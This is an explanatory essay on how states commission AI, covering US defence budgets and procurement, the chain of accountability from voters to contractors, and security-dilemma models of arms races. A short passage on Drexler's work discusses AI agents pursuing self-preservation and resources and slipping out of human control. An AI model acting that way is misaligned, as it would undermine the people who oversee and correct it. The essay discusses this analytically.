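# Governments and Militaries as Buyers of AI: National Power, Citizens' Welfare and Public Control

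## Who orders AI on behalf of a state, and who is meant to answer for it?

Governments buy artificial intelligence much as they buy aircraft or accounting software. Officials decide what task they want done, then pay a company or a government laboratory for a system that does it. Armed forces, spy agencies, police forces and ministries of industry all do this now, at a cost of billions of dollars a year. The requester is the person or body that decides what the system has to do and pays for it. The requester gets an AI service, a bounded task or capability supplied to order, such as sorting intelligence reports or steering a drone.

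Many of these orders aim to increase a state's relative power, meaning its military, economic or informational strength compared with other states. Citizens' welfare is how well the people of a state live, including their safety, income and liberties. A stronger state can make its citizens safer and richer, but it doesn't necessarily do so, and a lot depends on who places the orders and who can make those buyers explain their decisions.

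State orders for AI are of roughly three kinds: military, intelligence and domestic security, and industrial competition. An air force might pay for software that keeps a drone on course after an enemy has jammed the pilot's radio link. A border agency might buy a tool that picks out which travellers to question. A ministry might pay for a language model in the national language so that the country has its own capacity and local firms needn't rent a model from abroad. The ministry may never run that model itself.

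AI bought for one purpose can be used for another. Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs can also find crowds, and a model that a ministry paid for on behalf of local firms may end up in the army. Not every state purchase of AI has to do with rivals, either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions by four US agencies: the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War); the Department of Homeland Security; the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying; and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals.

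### AI as something one orders

The picture of AI as a set of services comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what AI systems do, which is perform tasks for someone. Drexler was arguing against the expectation that advanced AI would arrive as a single machine mind that has its own goals, rewrites itself and slips out of human control. On his view, an AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts in the world, is one product among many. Even an agent that works for days on a piece of software is providing a service if the job has an end.

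Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system takes in a text, produces a translation, and is finished. A better translator may need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology, but the job gives it no use for money or for staying switched on. Drexler builds on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals would lead an agent to the same intermediate goals, such as preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its technology. Drexler replies that the convergence argument depends on goals of indefinite scope that reach into the indefinite future. He argues that pursuing resources wastes effort on a task with limits, and that, by the orthogonality thesis, even a superhuman intelligence can work on such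 tasks.

This is reassuring, but Drexler adds that it would be natural for those same intermediate goals to be "hotly pursued by human organizations" that employ AI services. A state fits that description rather well, since it aims to survive indefinitely and wants resources and better technology than its neighbours have. The ministry that ordered the translation system may pursue these goals strongly, even though the system itself does not.

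Drexler recognizes the problem but doesn't resolve it. In his preface, he suggests that questions about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, and that his work draws attention to what humans might choose to do with the capabilities. He calls AI services neutral in their potential applications, but notes that a service to one person may be a threat to another, in areas such as privacy and military security. He also expects senior decision makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, even where the speed of battle pushes them to hand tactical control to machines. If he is right, a human will still have decided what to ask the machines for.

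The premise is open to doubt. Drexler himself allows that services, once coupled together, could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. AI safety researchers dispute how far developers can prevent either. But even if developers succeed completely, and every system does exactly the bounded job its requester specified, how well the public is served will depend on how wise the requests are and whose ends the requesters serve.

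### From the voter to the machine

In a democracy, the people who order AI for the state officially serve the voters, through a chain of delegation. US voters elect Congress and the president separately, and the two share control of the departments and agencies below them. In a parliamentary system, voters choose legislators, who choose the cabinet. In both systems, an agency then hires a contractor to build the AI system. Agencies in authoritarian states also write specifications and sign contracts, but voters cannot remove the people who set the priorities.

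Each link in the chain should pass something to the next. Voters give the people they elect a rough sense of what they want, and can vote them out, which is called electoral accountability. Legislators write laws that grant permission and money, with conditions on both. The president and the heads of departments set priorities, because no agency can do everything the law permits. The agency drafts a requirement, which states what the product has to do, and the contractor works out what data to use and which errors to tolerate. The order finally reaches the machine as a number to maximise. Information also has to travel back up the chain, with test results going to the agency, testimony and accounts going to Congress, and enough reaching voters for them to judge the people they elected.

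In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon receives 40,000 reports a day, but its analysts have time to read only 2,000. The agency wants a tool that scores every report and lists the most important first.

No voter asked for this tool. Some told their candidates that they wanted no more surprise attacks, and others that they didn't want the government reading their messages. Both wishes bear on the tool, but a ballot conveys neither precisely. The order starts in the middle of the chain, when the agency asks for money and the White House budget office puts the item into the president's yearly request to Congress. That request has historically been more of a negotiating gambit than a governing document, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Trump, Congress and the battle for the defence budget* (2026), and Congress then has to act twice.

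Congress first authorizes defence programmes through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Act sets up or continues programmes and guides how money is used, but doesn't provide the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). For the ranking tool, authorization might be one line in a funding table and a paragraph in a committee report, possibly in a classified annex, directing the agency to report the tool's error rate by a certain date. Such a paragraph has no legal force, though officials generally obey it.

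Appropriation provides the money, and under the Constitution no money may leave the Treasury without it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the bill starts in the defence subcommittees of the House and Senate appropriations committees. These subcommittees cover intelligence activities as well as the armed services. The agency may not spend more than the act gives it, and it has to ask before moving the tool's money to another purpose.

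Congress can also fund defence outside the yearly bills through reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures that limits debate in the Senate. It lets a simple majority pass a bill that would otherwise need 60 of the 100 senators to bring it to a vote. Defence money provided this way is mandatory funding, which doesn't depend on annual approval. Congress first used the procedure for a significant amount of defence money in 2025, about $150 billion according to the United States Studies Centre. If such a bill included the ranking tool, the majority party could fund it without the other party's votes.

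Conditions on the tool's use would be harder to include in a reconciliation bill than the money for it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that has no effect on spending or revenue. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A senator could probably object on this ground to a plain sentence forbidding the agency to use the tool on citizens, but not to the money for the tool.

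Once the agency has funding, it chooses a type of contract. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of standard terms. Other transaction agreements are flexible and fall outside that regulation and related ones, according to *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Officials and the company start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper". This attracts firms that don't normally sell to the government, but it may reduce accountability and transparency.

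Since March 2025, other transactions have been the default for software that the Pentagon buys through its fast-track software process, so the agency could well buy the ranking tool this way. If the company won its prototype agreement in open competition and the prototype works, the agency can give it the production order without a new competition. Production orders can be very large. GAO cites the Army's ten-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for soldiers. The programme ran into hardware and software problems, and the Army later cut it back.

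The contractor then has to build a tool that meets the requirement to show the most important reports first. To train the model, it needs a measure of importance that it can count, and an obvious candidate is whether analysts cited a report in a finished briefing. So the tool ranks highly whatever resembles the reports that analysts used in the past. A run of odd messages from a country that no one has briefed on for years lands at number 31,000, and nobody reads it. The country dropped out of sight because of a sensible engineering choice by the contractor, not because voters, Congress or the agency decided that it should.

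The agency would find the tool's ranking mistakes if it had an analyst read a random sample of low-ranked reports each week. It might then tell the committees in a closed session. Voters would hear nothing unless the tool failed badly enough to make the news or somebody leaked. They would probably also hear nothing if the agency replaced the feed of foreign reports with tips about residents. That change might need very little new code, because the tool would still produce a ranked list.

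### Answerable to citizens, or good for them?

Even if every link in the chain had held, and voters had known all about the tool and approved, it could still have been bad for them. Whether an order is answerable to citizens is a separate question from whether it does them good, though people often confuse the two.

Part of the confusion is in the word "representation". In *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin define it as acting in the best interest of the public, and then ask why rulers, who have the power to make people obey, would do so. The standard democratic answer is that rulers face elections. The opening chapter, *Elections and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 2012), sets out the claim that governments will act in the people's best interest if elections are freely contested, participation is wide and citizens have political liberties.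 This is a claim about cause and effect that could be false, so Przeworski and colleagues treat it as an open question whether accountability leads politicians to represent citizens at all.

Answering to voters may not make citizens better off when a government orders military AI. Voters may want dominance, and a government that keeps its promise to out-build a rival in autonomous weapons has fully answered to them, even if the rival keeps pace and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. Fear of voters can also distort the use of a tool that ranks people by suspicion. An agency head who expects to lose her job over one missed attack, but to hear nothing about a thousand innocent people under scrutiny, has a strong incentive to set the threshold for suspicion low.

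An agency that voters cannot influence, using a tool they have never heard of, may still protect people very well. Mansbridge describes how this can happen in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*. If a principal picks an agent who already shares the principal's objectives, the agent will do the job without monitoring or the threat of punishment, and will be expected to explain what was done more than to submit to sanctions. Many intelligence analysts presumably fit this description, having joined to keep people safe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a state's need for its people also ties it to their interests, even without votes.

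Relying on shared objectives is risky because citizens don't directly choose the people they are relying on. They elect a president and a legislature, who choose the agency's head, who hires the staff and the contractor. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the objectives still match ten years later. A foiled plot is evidence that the tool works, but not that citizens could have it changed or switched off if it began to work against them.

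## What AI are governments ordering, and for what stated purpose?

A tool for ranking intelligence reports would be a small purchase by the standards of 2026. In April that year the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion to spend on "next generation technology and autonomy" in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The sum was part of a $350 billion request for mandatory funding, so every dollar of it depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives this breakdown:

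| Budget line | Request ($ billion) | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone Dominance** | **53.6** | |
| Purchases of unmanned systems | 16.9 | Machines for the air, the sea surface, underwater and land |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, container platforms, commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets machines work together |
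| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises, upkeep |
| **Sovereign AI Infrastructure** | **46.0** | Computing centres and chips, mostly government-owned |
| **AI-Enabled Deterrence** | **2.4** | Classified |
| **AI strategy's lead projects** | **0.5** | Automation of cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

Much of this isn't AI in the sense of software that does a task. Only $4.5 billion of the drone money would go to the programs that coordinate the drones. These include what the Pentagon calls "intent-based tasking", in which an operator states an aim, presumably something like searching a valley, and the drones work out between them how to do it. The rest would pay for the drones themselves, for stopping other people's drones, and for the containers, transport and trained staff that keep a large fleet going.

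The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon body set up to develop and field autonomous drones in large numbers, requested the drone money. It took over from Replicator, a Biden-era plan to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the group's fiscal 2026 budget at $225.9 million. The 2027 request, including another $1 billion from the ordinary budget, would be about 240 times that.

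It is less clear what DAWG would do with so much money. The budget overview promises "mass procurement" of small drones, including ones that destroy themselves in the attack. But Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources, told reporters that most of the money would go to rapid innovation. He said research funds can buy equipment but don't usually buy a large lot of one thing. The two accounts may be compatible if the group buys many small batches and keeps changing the design. In that case, Congress would be paying the group to work out what the product should be.

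### Computers with no fixed task

The $46 billion for infrastructure is even less like an order for a service with defined limits. The Pentagon complains that its offices have bought clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, piecemeal and without connecting them. It wants a government-owned core, regional centres next to the headquarters that run operations abroad, and small containerized computers for use in the field. Contractors would own and run some of the capacity.

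DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes budget papers that describe several hardened data centres, all under construction at once and secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence. It gives $29.5 billion for this "AI Arsenal" but doesn't explain how that figure relates to the $46 billion. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gives the $46 billion as the figure for the "sovereign AI arsenal" and includes it in $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. A second MeriTalk report lists $4.2 billion for the same infrastructure in the procurement budget. These totals probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

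Officials want their own machines partly because secret work needs computers cut off from other networks. Ordinary commercial clouds don't provide these, as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has pointed out. Demand for computing capacity also exceeds supply. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," said Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, in September 2026.

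But the same data centre can run supply forecasts or surveillance programs, so approving it determines very little about how it will be used. An official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would also support AI in the rest of the federal government.

The classified line, by contrast, may well fund a definite task, but outsiders can't know what it is. The public explanation for the $2.4 billion, about ten times DAWG's entire 2026 budget, is that it "will accelerate disruptive capabilities".

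### The strategy and the suppliers

The smallest line, $0.5 billion, would add to money already going to seven projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo, sets out these projects. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed it on 9 January and wants an "AI-first" force. Three of the projects are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of using AI in combat, Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Agent Network develops AI agents for running battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two more projects are for intelligence, and the other two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for office work.

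Hegseth's instructions on how to buy may matter more than the projects. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. New AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also tells staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

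The Pentagon had begun buying from the leading AI companies before the strategy appeared. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In its announcement, the office referred to "critical national security challenges" (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The agreements also provide for an exchange of information between the Pentagon and the companies, so the companies help shape what the Pentagon requests.

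Those prototypes led to the tools now on classified networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to run their AI there: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* gives the purpose as "decision superiority". Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

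The Maven Smart System uses these models. The CDAO describes it as a platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time, and more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Michael has said that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI can help choose when to strike by taking into account the weather and the position of friendly forces. If so, humans still make the choice here that Drexler expected senior officials to keep. But the memo's Agent Network covers the whole kill chain, so this division of labour may not last.

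### How many people use GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil is the AI order that most Pentagon staff have encountered. The website opened in December 2025 and lets service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It offered Google's Gemini first, then added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 so that users could get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez puts it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

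Accounts of GenAI.mil's growth usually cite a jump from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, but both figures are somewhat misleading. They come from a talk by Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He also said that the 1.5 million were using AI "every day".

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that 80,000 people had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration came in, on what he called "homebrew" models made by the department's own laboratories, so that figure does not count GenAI.mil users. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes Mazol as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform at some point, and that about half a million seemed to use it pretty much every day. That is about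 one person in six, well below 1.5 million daily users but still a lot for a product less than a year old.

Most of the growth came early. The platform had passed a million users by the start of February, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Pentagon then reported 1.3 million in May, and the CDAO reported over 1.6 million at the end of June, when it moved another tool onto the platform. It looks as if many staff tried the platform when it first appeared on their screens, and others joined more slowly afterwards. An official's later claim, reported in Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, doesn't fit these figures, because two days earlier Mazol had put the number who had ever used the platform at 1.7 million. The officials may have been counting different things, such as accounts and people.

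Hegseth also wrote to the whole workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it" and use it immediately. His strategy makes future funding for AI tools depend mainly on measures of their use and their effect on missions. One official told Vincent that his team must put every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. A count of users therefore partly measures how well people follow orders. Another official said that a paid chatbot at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official also couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of them.

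There is little evidence of how useful the AI has been, and Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that nobody has yet shown whether the work done with it is any good. Michael's favourite example is a yearly report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours to write and now takes five hours. Another official called an AI-drafted report of this kind the best his team had produced in five years. Congress requires these reports in order to oversee the department, so legislators have a particular interest in whether somebody checks the drafts.

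### Intelligence, prisons and factories

Open Arsenal, one of the strategy's two intelligence projects, would use technical intelligence, such as what analysts learn about an enemy's equipment, to speed up the development of weapons against it, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". The other, Project Grant, is much less clear. It is meant to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office responsible, repeated that description almost word for word when he spoke to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*. It could mean software that suggests ways to unsettle an adversary and then measures the reaction, but that is a guess. The Pentagon also plans to extend commercial models to its secret and top secret networks, and to special access programmes, which are even more tightly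 restricted.

Civilian agencies, including those that handle domestic security, report their uses of AI to the White House budget office. In 2025 that office disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses, 70% more than the year before. Rogelberg highlights a clear example of a suspicion-ranking tool, a system that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct" and assign them security levels. If the system overestimates that potential, an inmate serves his sentence under harsher conditions than he should, while underestimating it puts other prisoners and guards at risk.

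Sometimes an agency can use a general-purpose chatbot to sort citizens' projects by political priority, without ordering a special system. Court documents show that staff at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk briefly led, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded projects connected with diversity. They cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for new heating and air conditioning.

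With industrial orders the state usually pays for the capacity to make things, and AI is only one of the things. The Pentagon's mandatory request included $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base, more than it wanted for drones and AI together. About $48.7 billion of that was for critical minerals, some of which go into chips and batteries. Three smaller bodies show how far the department has moved into finance:

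- The Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in supply chains and technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. It would receive $20 billion in credit subsidy, money that covers the expected cost of loans to the government and so supports a much larger volume of lending. The office shares in $200 billion of lending authority that Congress has already granted.
- The National Security Investment Fund would start with $1 billion and then live on its returns and on the sale of assets. It could invest in AI hardware and quantum computing, along with ports, energy and minerals.
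- The Economic Defense Unit, at $189 million, would coordinate the rest. It would have access to what the budget overview calls the "build and own" function, under which the government takes ownership stakes in companies and funds new factories.

It is impossible to work out AI's share from these figures, because a loan to a chip-packaging plant may help a missile maker as much as an AI company. The Pentagon also plans to draw on the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for science and technology. In his memo, Hegseth promises to use the programme's computing platform to benefit "warfighters and capability developers". Researchers in other fields might also gain a great deal from the platform, but the memo focuses on its military use.

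### What the orders are supposed to be for

Officials give roughly three reasons for these orders: to protect citizens, to keep the country ahead of rivals, or to raise living standards. They discuss some of these reasons much more than others.

Protection is most clearly the stated purpose of the counter-drone funding, which is meant to keep "critical infrastructure and personnel" intact under sustained attack. The announcement of the eight classified-network agreements promises tools to "safeguard the nation against any threat". Suppliers also use this language. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) appeals to the needs of "the people responsible for defending the country".

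Living standards hardly appear in these stated purposes. Hegseth's memo opens with an executive order in which President Trump makes American AI dominance a means "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The memo then takes up national security and drops human flourishing. That is understandable in a defence department, but it shows how a broad aim can narrow as it is delegated. The industrial orders come closest to promising prosperity. The investment fund is supposed to bring "long-term economic and national security benefits", and the Economic Defense Unit is to build "national economic power". Even these aims are about the nation's strength and don't mention wages or prices.

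The other stated purposes are mostly about rivalry. In six pages, Hegseth uses "dominance" six times (once quoting the president) and "race" five times, and he never mentions citizens. The $46 billion for computing is meant to provide "enduring strategic advantage", and the lead projects are meant to help the department "stay ahead of our adversaries". Lopez (2026), in *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization*, reported that Hegseth promised to "expand American military dominance for decades to come" when the Pentagon published the whole budget. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

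Michael has gone further and used competition with China to argue about domestic politics. In June he said he was worried by Americans' opposition to data centres, because China has plenty of electricity and "there's no community resistance in China". People who live near a planned data centre may object because of its demands on power and water, but Michael treats their objection as an obstacle to competing with China. His remark is an American official's description of China, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing is ordering or why.

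American officials who emphasize beating China may also care about the public. Someone who believes that only a superior force deters attack may use "dominance" to mean safety. The stated purpose may also depend on the audience. Hegseth was writing to commanders he wanted to hurry, the budget overview was addressed to legislators who would have to fund it, and a company announcing military work has employees and customers to reassure. Officials and OpenAI have described several purposes for the chatbots on GenAI.mil alone. Michael presents them as a way to get through drudgery such as job descriptions, OpenAI connects them with defending the country, and Hegseth told staff that by mastering them "we will outpace our adversaries".

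Contract language is more binding, but it can be too broad to rule out much. The July 2025 agreements are for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The "or" means that a tool, probably even improved spreadsheet software, can qualify without giving anyone an advantage over a rival.

Instructions that require trade-offs are better evidence of what officials want than praise is. Hegseth praised speed, and he told his staff which risks to accept to achieve it, gave a board the power to waive rules that cause delays, and ordered monthly reports on how fast the lead projects deploy their systems. He also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could in principle include whether Americans are safer, but he let the CDAO decide what to count.

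## When does seeking power over rivals leave citizens worse off?

A bigger drone fleet makes a country's citizens safer if its rivals don't respond. If a rival expands its fleet too, both countries have paid for more drones, neither has gained an advantage, and each has more to fear. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines it as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure.

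People can usually make their homes safer without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Navies are different because a fleet large enough to keep shipping lanes open, as Britain needed, can also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany began building a strong navy before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked what their own could do to German colonies and shipping. Similarly, software that coordinates drones to hold a valley could probably also help to seize it.

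The dilemma can arise even between states that both want peace. Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. They would all rather have stag, but a hunter who suspects that another is about to leave has a good reason to leave first. For states, hunting the stag means disarming together, and the hunter left at his post is a disarmed country with an armed neighbour. No higher authority can hold the neighbour to an agreement. Even a government that trusts its neighbour's current leaders doesn't know who will be in charge there in ten years.

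In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a British army memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money" to be no better off. Nicholson favoured building, but Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

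Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. They think arming costs only money, so they buy more weapons whenever they are in doubt. They also assume the other side knows they are peaceful, and take any objection as a sign that it plans aggression. When the US Senate discussed the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty.

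### Is a state's position a goal or a means?

A country makes an absolute gain when it ends up with more than it had, and a relative gain when it ends up further ahead of a rival, or less far behind. The two can conflict. Suppose a research agreement would be worth 3 to one country and 5 to its rival. Signing would make the first country richer, but its position relative to its rival would worsen by 2.

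In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that scholars who expected international institutions to help states cooperate had misunderstood how the lack of a world government holds states back. The political scientist Lieshout quotes him as saying that states' fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from gaining on them. A state will therefore turn down an agreement, even one with large absolute gains, if it expects its partners to gain more. On this account, the country in the example refuses the 3.

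When a government refuses a deal that would give it 3 and its rival 5, its citizens may or may not be worse off. Lieshout explains Grieco's point by saying that relative capability is the ultimate basis of a state's security. A government that refuses because it fears what the rival would do with the 5 is trying to protect people. If it refuses because it can't bear to come second, its citizens lose the 3 and get nothing in return.

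Robert Powell showed in a 1991 article on absolute and relative gains that the first kind of refusal can be explained without assuming that states care about position. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but a state that pulls ahead today may be able to use its lead in an attack tomorrow. If states would lose little enough by fighting that attack is a real danger, they avoid unequal agreements, much as Grieco expected. If they would lose too much, they can accept such agreements. Concern about position then depends on the danger of attack, and a government that refuses harmless agreements when there is little danger must have some other motive.

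What the states are dividing also matters. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's work, uses the example of the disputed border between India and China. If India accepts the present line, China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. Any division of land is relative in this sense. By contrast, both countries can use an AI model that predicts floods without leaving less of it for the other.

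The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991) accepted that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more than two. If Japan spends money to hold back South Korea, for example, other countries share the benefit but only Japan pays. American officials often describe AI as a race with China alone, the case in which relative gains matter most. But other countries also buy, sell and develop AI, so Snidal's argument suggests that this description exaggerates how much a government should worry about who gains more.

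### A contest between two states

Economists study arming as a contest in which each side spends money to get a larger share of something both want. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out the standard version. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Two states each have an income of 100. They compete for a prize V worth 40, which might be a disputed stretch of sea or control of a market. State 1 spends g₁ on arms, state 2 spends g₂, and they divide the prize in proportion to what they spent. The citizens of state 1 end up with

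100 − g₁ + V × g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

which is their income after paying for arms, plus their share of the prize. If neither state arms, they split the prize evenly, and each has 120.

That is the best result for the two states together, but it won't last. If state 2 has no arms, state 1 can take the whole prize by spending almost nothing, and its citizens get nearly 140. State 2 can do the same to state 1.

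If state 1 buys one more unit of arms, it spends 1 and gains V × g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)², the extra share multiplied by the value of the prize. This return shrinks as state 1 buys more, so a government that wants the most for its citizens stops buying when the return falls to 1. The states are identical, so both settle on the same spending, g. The return is then V × g / (2g)², or V / (4g). It equals 1 when g is V / 4, which is 10.

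Each state therefore spends 10, wins half of the prize and ends up with 100 − 10 + 20, or 110. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. If the other still spends 10, a state that cuts its spending to 5 gets about 108, one that raises it to 15 gets 109, and one that disarms completely gets 100. Each state's citizens are 10 worse off than if nobody had armed, although neither government made a mistake or wished the other harm.

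This loss can occur without any fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that two states can settle peacefully and still divide the prize according to the arms each could have used. They also include a measure, m, of how effective arms are in deciding the outcome. In the example, m is 1. Each state spends m × V / 4, so if m were 0.5, each would spend 5 and keep 115. If AI makes a lead in arms more decisive, both states in this model will spend more and be poorer.

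The states are more likely to stay unarmed if they face the same choice every year, as Jervis points out about such games in general. Suppose each promises to stay unarmed as long as the other does. A state that cheats gets nearly 140 in the first year, then 110 a year instead of 120. The promise holds if both governments value next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. If cheating takes two years to discover, they have to value next year at least about 82% as much. Inspection helps by exposing cheating sooner, but inspectors can count ships more easily than they can work out what a drone's software will do after the next update.

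### When the requester wants the rival to lose

So far each government has cared only about its own citizens. Now suppose the requester also wants the rival to do badly. He maximises his own state's payoff minus λ times the rival's payoff, where λ measures how much he cares about the rival's loss. At λ = 0 he doesn't care about it, and at λ = 0.5 he counts each unit the rival loses as half a unit gained at home.

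Because the prize is fixed, every unit he wins is one his rival doesn't get. Each unit is therefore worth 1 + λ to him, although his citizens still receive only 1. He behaves as if the prize were worth (1 + λ)V, and if both requesters are like him, each spends (1 + λ)V / 4, which is 15 when λ = 0.5.

| Situation | State 1 spends | State 2 spends | State 1's citizens have | State 2's citizens have |
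|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state arms | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Only state 2 arms | 0 | 10 | 100 | 130 |
| Both requesters care only about their own citizens | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 |
| Only state 1's requester has λ = 0.5 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 109.6 | 106.4 |
| Both requesters have λ = 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 105 | 105 |
| Both requesters have λ = 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Rivalry causes the fall from 120 to 110, and even a government entirely devoted to its citizens can't avoid it by acting alone. The further fall from 110 to 105 comes from what the requesters want. At λ = 1, when each requester cares as much about the rival's loss as about a gain at home, the two states together spend 40 competing for a prize of 40.

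The most instructive case may be the one in which only state 1's requester has this aim. State 1 outspends its rival by three to two, so it wins 60% of the prize, or 24, but it pays 14.4 for arms. This leaves its citizens with 0.4 less than they would have had under an ordinary government. Its requester can still truthfully report a new lead of 3.2 over the rival, and some voters might think the lead worth the lost income.

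If state 2 responds in kind and its requester also adopts λ = 0.5, its citizens drop from 106.4 to 105. They do better if their government keeps caring about their income and lets the other side overspend. The argument that a state must race because its rival is racing is therefore a bad one as long as the prize is all there is to lose.

Wanting the rival to lose also makes agreements harder to keep, because hurting the rival becomes another reason to cheat. In the yearly version of the contest, a promise to stay unarmed between two requesters with λ = 0.5 holds only if they value next year at least four-fifths as much as this year, up from two-thirds.

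### What if there is more to lose than the prize?

In the example with a prize of 40, a state that loses everything it competed for still has an income of 100, but real defeat can be much worse. Jervis writes that the worst consequence of being exploited is loss of sovereignty, and that this harms some peoples more than others, depending for instance on how far the victor shares their culture and ideology.

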